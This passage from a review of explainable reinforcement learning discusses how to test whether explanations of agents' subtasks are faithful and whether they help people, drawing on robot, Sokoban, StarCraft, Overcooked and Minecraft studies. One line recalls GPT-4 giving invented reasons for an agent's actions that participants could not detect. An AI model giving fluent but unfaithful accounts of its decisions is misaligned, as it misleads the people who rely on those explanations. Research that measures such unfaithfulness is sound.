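| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
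| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

These are very poor results for policies that complete nearly all of the same simulated tasks under the original instructions. The new instruction did reach the networks, since simple classifiers could accurately identify the newly named object from their internal activity. But that information rarely determined which object the robot picked up. Decoding a subtask's name from an agent's internal activity is therefore weak evidence that the name controls what the agent does.

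Whether a policy learns to use its instruction seems to depend on its training scenes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an experiment of 21,350 episodes in which a robot policy ignored its instruction wherever the layout of the objects predicted the task. In another group of tasks, ten goals shared a single scene, so only the instruction could show which to pursue. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction in these tasks with a random sentence, success fell from at least 97% to 12% or less for all four policies.

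The block-stacking agent should do well on an instruction swap, because the game scatters the blocks at random and the same room can appear with many instructions. Its 94% success among distracting blocks is indirect evidence for this. A direct test would be easy, since researchers would only need to change the two words that the base policy receives.

### Two tests of the stated reason

If the agent passes these checks and really is getting a blue block, there are two ways to test whether it is doing so in order to stack it.

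In one test, the prerequisite is already met when the episode starts. The agent holds a blue block, and another is in the room. If the agent normally gets a block because it needs to hold one, it should now skip "Get blue" and look for the other block.

The other way to check is to remove the value of stacking. Researchers can change the instruction to "Find red", which makes a stack of blue blocks useless. Or they can keep the instruction "Stack blue", reward the agent only for standing next to a blue block, and continue training. In either case, an agent that got the block in order to stack it should stop getting it.

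Shu and colleagues ran neither test, so the table's entries are predictions. The table includes an agent that simply picks up a blue block whenever its hands are empty.

| Change | Gets the block in order to stack it | Picks up a blue block whenever its hands are empty | Always begins with "Get blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts with a blue block in its hands | Skips "Get blue" | Skips "Get blue" | Selects "Get blue" anyway |
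| The instruction changes to "Find red" | Goes straight to a red block | Gets a blue block if it can | Gets a blue block first |
| Stacking no longer earns a reward, and training continues | Soon drops "Get blue" | Drops it slowly | Drops it slowly |

The middle column shows why one test isn't enough. An agent whose only goal is to hold a block would pass the free-block test, because that test shows only that the agent gets a block in order to hold it. The other test connects holding the block with stacking.

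Researchers also need ordinary episodes for comparison. If the agent selects "Get blue" in 98 of 100 ordinary episodes but in only 10 of 100 episodes where it already holds a block, the explanation has good support. If it still selects "Get blue" in 95 of 100 episodes where it already holds a block, the choice is probably a habit.

The agent's stochastic temporal grammar (STG) complicates the free-block test because its starting probabilities, which come from earlier successes that began with empty hands, still affect the agent's first choice. Suppose the instruction policy responds correctly to the free block and gives "Find blue" 0.8 and "Get blue" 0.2, while the STG gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying these gives 0.08 and 0.18, so after rescaling, the agent selects "Get blue" with a probability of about 0.69. It would usually try to get a block it already holds, even though its neural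 network gave a higher probability to looking for the other one. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with all the STG's probabilities equal to find out whether the habit comes from the STG or the network.

Changing the instruction to remove the value of stacking can fail to reveal a habit triggered by the instruction's wording. If the agent has learned to begin with "Get blue" whenever its instruction is "Stack blue", it will stop doing so when the instruction is "Find red", and it will seem to have chosen "Get blue" in order to stack the blue object.

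Retraining avoids this by keeping the words the same, but it isn't a clean test either. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, so changing the reward doesn't affect the agent's behavior until training alters the network. With enough training, even a habit should fade, because wasted decisions delay the reward. Researchers could instead measure how quickly the agent drops "Get blue" and compare that with how quickly it drops a step they know to be a habit, such as lighting a lamp that makes no difference.

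### Habits in rats, people and a video game

Psychologists use very similar tests to tell goal-directed actions from habits. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two of these tests in animals that have learned to press a lever for food. In contingency degradation, the food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses, and an animal that was pressing to get food presses less. In devaluation, the animal first eats as much of the food as it wants. If it then keeps pressing, psychologists usually call the pressing a habit.

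Researchers who see an animal or person keep responding for a devalued reward may wrongly conclude that it is acting out of habit, when it still wants the reward. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) re-examined studies in which most people kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten plenty of. They might have wanted the food for later, or pressed out of boredom. In a new experiment with 107 people, the devalued outcome cost them money, and most of them stopped responding. The same mistake is possible with an agent. If a blue block is in the way of the red one, the agent has a good reason to pick up the blue block even when stacking is worthless.

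A test can also miss real habits. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a version of that test in which responding prevented the reward, and it didn't reveal the habits it was meant to measure.

Ward and colleagues discuss a case where this kind of test exposed a false explanation of a reinforcement learning agent. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. The trained agent appeared to run to the right to get the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did stop heading for the end when the coin was in front of it.

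An agent may also have several reasons at once. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and no single benefit would be enough. If one of these benefits were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she might still give, even though that benefit was part of her reason. To avoid missing such reasons in an agent, researchers would have to guarantee every relevant combination of outcomes, which is infeasible.

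### The agent's own levels or a surrogate

Saulières counts 54 works that give the agent an understandable policy from the start, including the hierarchical ones, and 34 that rely on a surrogate. Half of the surrogates are decision trees.

When the block-stacking agent's top level selects "Get blue", the name comes from the agent itself. The rest of the explanation, "because it must hold one", comes from a list of prerequisites that the agent doesn't use to make decisions, so it still needs the two tests. With a surrogate, even the conditions that supposedly led to the action come from a different model, so researchers must first check how well that model matches the agent.

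The usual measure is fidelity, which *ReShap* (2026) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar measure for the decision tree behind its opportunity chains, averaged over 100 episodes in each of six environments. Its table also includes results for a tree of unlimited size and the best result from an earlier method, which uses equations to describe how the agent's actions affect the game.

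| Environment | Small tree, used for explanations | Unlimited tree | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 97.4% | 86.0% | 94.7% |
| CartPole | 96.8% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar | 88.7% | 86.8% | 69.7% |
| Taxi | 82.4% | 86.2% | 74.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker | 68.0% | 69.3% | 56.9% |

The small tree is easier to read and loses little accuracy, so it is a sensible choice. It also has an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The earlier method's equations describe the game, so they can show only why an action "would be a good idea, rather than why the agent chose it". That criticism applies equally to a subtask graph.

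In BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot learns to walk on two legs, the tree's action differs from the agent's at nearly one step in three. An explanation of such a step would attribute the agent's action to facts that lead to a different action under the tree's rules. A program can detect this error by comparing the two actions, and it should give no explanation when they differ.

The 97% accuracy in StarCraft II seems much more reliable, but the remaining errors could fall on the decisions that most need explaining. If an agent builds barracks at only 2 steps in 100, a tree that never predicts barracks can still be 98% accurate. Subtasks that enable later ones are often rare because the agent may need to do them only once, so researchers should report accuracy separately for each action.

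The surrogate can also predict the right action without using the same features as the agent. In a room with only one block, a tree could predict "pick up" perfectly from whether a block is within reach, while the agent also responds to the block's colour. The two would disagree only when other blocks appeared. The figures in the table cover only the tree. The part of the explanation that names the enabled action comes from a separate neural network and a causal graph that people drew, so 97% is not the accuracy of the whole explanation.

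### Plans inside agents without named subtasks

Most agents have no named subtasks, but some form plans that researchers can find inside their networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no built-in hierarchy and no explicit model of the game.

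The researchers guessed that, for each square of the board, the agent might track the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. For many squares, the agent will never do one or both of these. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict both. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that received only the board. Together, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions also became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect if it were planning.

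The robots that encoded the right object and grasped the wrong one show why such predictions aren't enough. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans. They made levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. Each probe has learned a pattern of activity for each answer, and the researchers added these patterns to the network:

new activity at a square = old activity + pattern for the chosen answer

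The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. In levels about the agent's own path, the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route 90.1% to 98.8% of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. In levels about a box's path, it did so 56.2% to 80.6% of the time. Random patterns of similar strength worked 27.8% to 33.7% of the time for the agent's path and 4.1% to 31.5% for the box's.

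This is good evidence that the agent's plans influence its behaviour. It would be reasonable to explain that the agent is pushing a box to the right on its way to a particular target. But the plan consists of moves and pushes, so it doesn't specify what each one makes possible. People also chose the two quantities being probed, much as they choose the subtasks in a hierarchy.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that probes aren't always necessary. They studied a network of the same type with 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They inspected all the channels and identified 59 that together hold the plan. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a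 random 37 of the plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing the channels. Edits to the channels for box movements produced the intended action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They found similar channels in four other separately trained networks.

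The same approach could help with the block-stacking agent. While it is getting the first block, its top level hasn't selected "Put blue", but its network may already represent that subtask. A probe that predicted "Put blue" would be weak evidence of this, because it might only be detecting the instruction "Stack blue". If researchers could weaken that representation and the agent then stopped getting the block, they would have direct evidence that it gets the block in order to put it on the other one.

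### Testing explanations claim by claim

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any action, so researchers have begun to automate these checks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how its policy decides. Its method trains a robot policy by rewarding reasoning that fits what the robot observes and is consistent from step to step. The resulting policy was 1.6 times as responsive to rare, altered situations as a leading alternative. However, reasoning can meet both criteria without having produced the action.

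*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on the policy itself. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into claims. It tests uncertain claims by editing the game's state and running the policy again. To test the claim that a certain resource led to an action, for example, it removes the resource and checks whether the action changes. It then removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

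The researchers used three agents that play the survival game Crafter, one that looks for diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids fighting. To score an explanation, another language model derived five predictions from it about what the agent would do in altered states, and the program ran the agent to see which came true. Over 41 scenarios, the average score was 0.46 with checks of the draft explanation against the agent and 0.17 without them. For "why" questions, the scores were 0.54 and 0.13. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft, without testing it on the agent, raised the average only to 0.18.

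The unchecked explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, so fluent writing doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Even with the checks, fewer than half of the predictions came true. Some of those failures may come from the evaluator, which can misread an explanation or propose a poor test. The checks also more than double the text that the language models process.

The choice of edit matters when testing enabling explanations. Kim and colleagues give the example of a claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. They suggest removing the iron from the state and running the agent again. But an agent that makes pickaxes to gather iron might still make one when no iron is in view, because it expects to find some later, and the program would wrongly reject the claim. A better first test would be to put a stone pickaxe in the agent's inventory. If the agent still makes another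 one, it is probably not making pickaxes to gather iron.

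## Testing whether the explanations help people

An explanation can be faithful to the agent and still not help anyone, because people may overlook it, misunderstand it or already know what it contains. To test this, researchers have to show the explanation to people and measure what they can do afterwards. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

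### What researchers can measure

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on subjective measures, which record what people think of an explanation. They compare several objective alternatives, which record what people do with it.

| Measure | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
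| Next action | Predict the agent's next move | People may guess it, and one move reveals little about a long task |
| Next subtask | Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Most agents have no agreed subtasks to check the answer against |
| Overall goal | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Change of action | Say what would have to be different for the agent to act differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
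| Joint performance | Complete a task with the agent | A team may do well without any explanation |
| Conflict | Work beside the agent while researchers count blocked paths and duplicated work | It is difficult to measure |
| Time taken | Answer questions or finish a task | It varies a lot for unrelated reasons |

Asking participants to predict the agent's next subtask is the best test for enabling explanations. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true subtask, so they expect researchers to label the subtasks by hand. An agent with a hierarchical policy largely avoids this problem, because its program can log every subtask it selects. A participant who predicts "Find blue" is correct if the block-stacking agent then selects that subtask.

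Researchers need to ask people about situations that the explanations didn't cover, so that people can't copy the answers from the explanations. Someone who has just read that the agent will look for the other block next can predict that step without understanding how the agent works.

Many studies also measure workload, usually with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand and effort. The ratings are subjective but useful for evaluating explanations that arrive while someone is busy.

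### Why satisfaction doesn't show understanding

Towers and colleagues compared ratings with performance directly. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman* with different rewards: one ate dots, one ate energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. The researchers then showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

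| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their answers with it were only slightly more accurate than guessing. They rated the reward forecast lowest, yet their answers with it were the second most accurate. Most of its advantage came from the agent that was trying to lose, because the forecast was negative only for that agent.

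People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. After reading a description of the next action, they were right 20.8% of the time when they felt "very confident" and 28.6% of the time when they felt "unconfident".

A likely reason is that people rate how easily they followed the explanation, and a short sentence about one action is easy to follow. They can't tell from it what they still don't know about the agent. Enabling explanations are especially prone to this problem because they are short and fluent, and they give a purpose. The participants who couldn't detect GPT-4's invented reasons in the rescue mission had the same difficulty.

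The two explanations about the future did better than the two about the present. This is mildly encouraging for enabling explanations, although neither explanation about the future named a subtask.

### Predicting what a StarCraft agent will do

The best direct evidence comes from the 90-person study in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. It used three scenarios built in StarCraft II:

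- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and destroys the enemy's.
- In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant control separate parts of the map. Together they build a series of structures that leads to an elite unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

The study compared three conditions. In the first, participants received distal explanations, which include the later action that the current one enables. In the second, they received causal explanations from the researchers' earlier model, which give the agent's goal and the quantities that its action affects, but no later action. In the third, they only saw what the agent did. Each participant went through all three scenarios, with a different condition for each, and 30 people saw each pairing of scenario and condition, such as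 rescue with causal explanations.

In each scenario, participants watched four clips of the agent and could ask "why?" and "why not?" as often as they liked. They then watched four new clips and chose the agent's next action from three options, or answered "I don't know". In the collaborative scenario, they instead chose what they would do next to help the agent. The proportions of correct answers were as follows.

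| Scenario | Distal explanations | Causal explanations | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Rescue | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Collaborative | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

(The paper also prints 0.50 for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but only 0.53 reproduces its test statistics.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. Some of the tests treat all 120 answers in a cell as independent, although each person gave four. This makes the results look more certain than they are. Tests on each person's total score lead to the same conclusions about distal explanations.

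The researchers don't know why the collaborative scenario was so different. One plausible reason is that it consists of a chain of structures, each needed for a later one, and the participant has to supply what the agent needs. A participant who knows what the agent's current action is meant to enable is close to knowing how to help. In the rescue scenario, by contrast, people were right 62% of the time without an explanation, so common sense may have been enough to answer many of the questions.

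The gain may not come entirely from the enabled action, because the distal explanations also take their reasons from a model of the agent instead of a model of the game. The study didn't test those reasons without the enabled action, so we can't separate the two effects.

In this study, the ratings agreed with the predictions. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations got the highest possible rating for understanding 42% of the time, compared with 19% for causal explanations. These ratings didn't differ significantly in the other two scenarios. Satisfaction can therefore match understanding, but researchers have to measure understanding to know whether it does.

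### Cooking with an agent that announces its subtasks

Fernandes and Sardinha tested an agent that, unlike the StarCraft agents, has named subtasks. It plays Overcooked with people in real time and announces which of its twelve predefined subtasks it has selected. The researchers used existing low-level policies and trained a new high-level policy for one kitchen, where a central counter forces the two cooks to walk around it or pass things across.

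In a pilot with eight students, the agent announced its subtask at every step, and nobody could keep up. The researchers therefore allowed it to speak only on four triggers:

- **Blocking:** the human is on the agent's target tile or close to its path ("Excuse me, I want to...").
- **Critical path:** the agent selects a subtask that is essential to progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup.
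- **Distance:** the agent has walked a set number of tiles since its last announcement.
- **Subtask change:** the agent switches to a new subtask ("Now I'll...").

It also had to wait at least six seconds between announcements.

The analysis covers 38 people, of whom 14 received no explanations, 14 read them and 10 heard them. Each played four sessions of 80 seconds. Players with explanations scored 114 on average and those without scored 125. The study therefore provides no evidence that explanations helped, and it doesn't show that they hurt performance either, because the difference was not significant (p = 0.136).

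Players with explanations improved by 9.3 points per session, compared with 4.6 for players without them, although this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But the group with explanations may have improved faster mainly because it started further behind. If the scores are averages over the four sessions, as seems likely, a straight-line fit puts that group at about 100 in the first session and 128 in the last. The group without explanations would have gone from about 118 to 132, and so still finished ahead.

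The clearest result was that people who heard explanations felt a weaker bond with the agent as a partner. They rated the bond 3.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.26 for people who read the explanations and 4.65 for people who got none. The spoken group differed significantly from both of the others, which did not differ significantly from each other. Workload was about the same for speech and text.

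Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the lower bond to the agent's ability to change its subtask at any step, even right after announcing it. People treat a teammate's spoken intention as a commitment and notice when the teammate breaks it. One participant who heard the agent expected to become more synchronised with it over time but felt increasingly blocked. Broken commitments were easier to miss with text, because some players didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment.

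This account fits the comments, but the experiment didn't test it. The voice came from each participant's web browser, and a poor synthetic voice might weaken the bond by itself. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing this agent with one that uses the same voice but has to finish each subtask it announces.

The announcements named only the current subtask, not what it would make possible. A newcomer can't tell from "I'll place the onion in the pot" that the pot needs another onion before the soup can cook. The study therefore tested only the naming of subtasks, not enabling explanations. Still, some participants wanted to know more than the agent's next step. One complained that coordinating with the agent was impossible and wanted to divide up the tasks with it. An enabling explanation would give such a player part of what was missing, since a prerequisite still holds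 after the agent switches subtasks.

### Novices gained and experts lost

Most of the Overcooked players were experienced gamers, who rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Their experience may have mattered, because an earlier experiment found opposite effects in novices and experts. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had 30 people build a four-level house in Minecraft with a robot partner that gathered and crafted materials. Each person worked with a silent robot, one that displayed a short phrase about what it was doing, and one that displayed its decision tree.

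The researchers divided the participants into 13 novices and 17 experts according to how fast they had built the house alone. The novices finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with the silent robot, but the decision tree didn't help them. The experts were slower with explanations than without. They also did worse when the robot showed both how it interpreted their behaviour and how it chose its own.

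People had designed this robot's decision trees by hand, so the explanations were accurate by construction, and false explanations can't have caused the experts' losses. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful partner would do, and that reading the explanations took more attention than it was worth. The groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after seeing two clusters in the building times, so the split needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

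The ratings again differed from the performance results. Novices and experts together judged the robot with the decision tree to be more intelligent and a better teammate than the silent one, although the tree didn't make either group faster.

A separate experiment by the same team helps explain what the short phrases lack. In it, 48 people watched the robot work and answered questions every two minutes. Neither kind of explanation helped them know what was happening at that moment, which they could see for themselves. Both helped them understand how the robot made decisions, but only the decision tree helped them predict what it would do next.

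A short phrase such as "It is getting a blue block" doesn't help much with prediction. A full decision tree helps more but is slow to read. An enabling explanation adds only a few words to the phrase and gives some information about the future. Nobody has measured during joint work whether those few words are enough.

### Explanations that include prerequisites

Two recent studies come closer to answering this question, though in both, people watched the agents rather than working with them. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain teams of agents that each act on their own limited view of the world. Their program records the order of tasks across many episodes, then turns the result into sentences. For example, it might output that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may need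 to be complete too.

The researchers tested these explanations on 21 people, using a simulated search-and-rescue team. Each participant also used a baseline that applied an older single-agent method to every agent separately and merged the results. People predicted the team's behaviour significantly better with the new explanations, whether the question was when the agents would do a task, why they wouldn't, or what they would do afterwards, and the effects were very large. However, the baseline was weak because it left out uncertain conditions and could include irrelevant ones. The study also had no group without explanations.

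The same team tested a summary of the order of tasks on 20 people, who on average answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with it and 3.1 with the baseline. But they rated the new summary significantly higher on only one of seven satisfaction scales, completeness, so their ratings did not reflect most of the improvement.

The words "must" and "may" in these explanations come from the order in which the agents worked, so the program can present a habit as a prerequisite. Testing whether people can predict the agents' behaviour may not reveal this error. If an agent lights a lamp before getting a block only out of habit, someone told that it must do so will still predict its behaviour correctly until the lamp breaks. Correct predictions in ordinary situations therefore show that an explanation is useful, but not that the agent has to follow the order it describes.

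*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), the other study, used cause-and-effect diagrams in a small strategy game. One diagram links the agent's barracks to its ranged units, and those units to a fall in the enemy's heavy units, which is close to an opportunity chain. Eight experienced strategy players predicted correctly 8 times out of 8 with the diagrams. Without the diagrams, they could look back at earlier moments and see a score for each feature's influence, and they predicted correctly 4 times out of 8. The researchers present this as exploratory, and a gap of four answers could easily be chance.

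### A study that could settle the question

None of these experiments compares an enabling explanation with one that omits only the enabled subtask. This comparison would need four groups that differ only in the sentence they read while watching the agent.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Current subtask | "It is fetching a dax." |
| Usual order | "It is fetching a dax. It usually goes to the gate next." |
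| Enabling explanation | "It is fetching a dax because it must hold one before it can open the gate." |

The game should contain invented objects, such as the "dax" here, with prerequisites that nobody can guess. An adult would learn little from an explanation of block stacking, because everyone knows that you have to hold a block before you can put it down. The agent should have named subtasks, and researchers should first confirm by experiment that the prerequisites are real and that the agent acts because of them. Otherwise, the enabling group would be learning something false.

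After the training clips, participants would watch 20 new scenes without explanations. Each scene would stop at a decision, and participants would choose the agent's next subtask from a list. Ten scenes would be ordinary. In the other ten, the researchers would have changed something that matters, for instance by starting the agent with a dax in its hands or removing the gate. The main measure would be the number of correct answers in the ten changed scenes, because memorising the usual order wouldn't help much there. People who know why the agent fetches a dax should expect it to skip that step when it already has one.

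Each person should see only one kind of explanation. Showing each person several kinds would require fewer people, but they would remember the prerequisites they learned in one condition during the next.

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect. If scores in the changed scenes had a standard deviation of 2, a medium effect would be one more correct answer out of ten. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

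n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here, z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real effect. The study has two main comparisons, of the enabling explanation with the current subtask and with the usual order. Splitting the usual 5% risk of a false alarm between them gives each 2.5%, so z₁ is 2.24. For an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect, z₂ is 0.84. The formula then gives

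n = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 76

The standard deviation is itself an estimate, so a small correction raises this to 78 people per group, or 312 in total. The StarCraft study excluded 16 of 106 participants for failing checks or answering carelessly. To allow for similar losses, researchers should recruit 92 people per group, or 368 in total. The Overcooked study had 14 people in one group and 24 in the other, which gave it only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium effect on the score.

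If the enabling group did better than both of the others, stating the prerequisite would have helped. If it only matched the usual-order group, a learned table of what follows what would be enough for this purpose, and designers would not need to test prerequisites. If it only matched the current-subtask group, the enabled subtask would add nothing people can use. Participants should also rate their confidence in each answer, because an explanation that made them more confident but no more accurate would do harm.

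A useful secondary task would be finding the cause of a mistake, as in the randomised trial of 70 people in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). Tasks in which people work with the agent should wait for a second experiment, because differences in players' skill and reading speed would make the effect of the explanation harder to see. That experiment should deliberately recruit both novices and experts. To show that novices gain half a standard deviation more than experts, it would need about four times as many people as a simple comparison of two groups.
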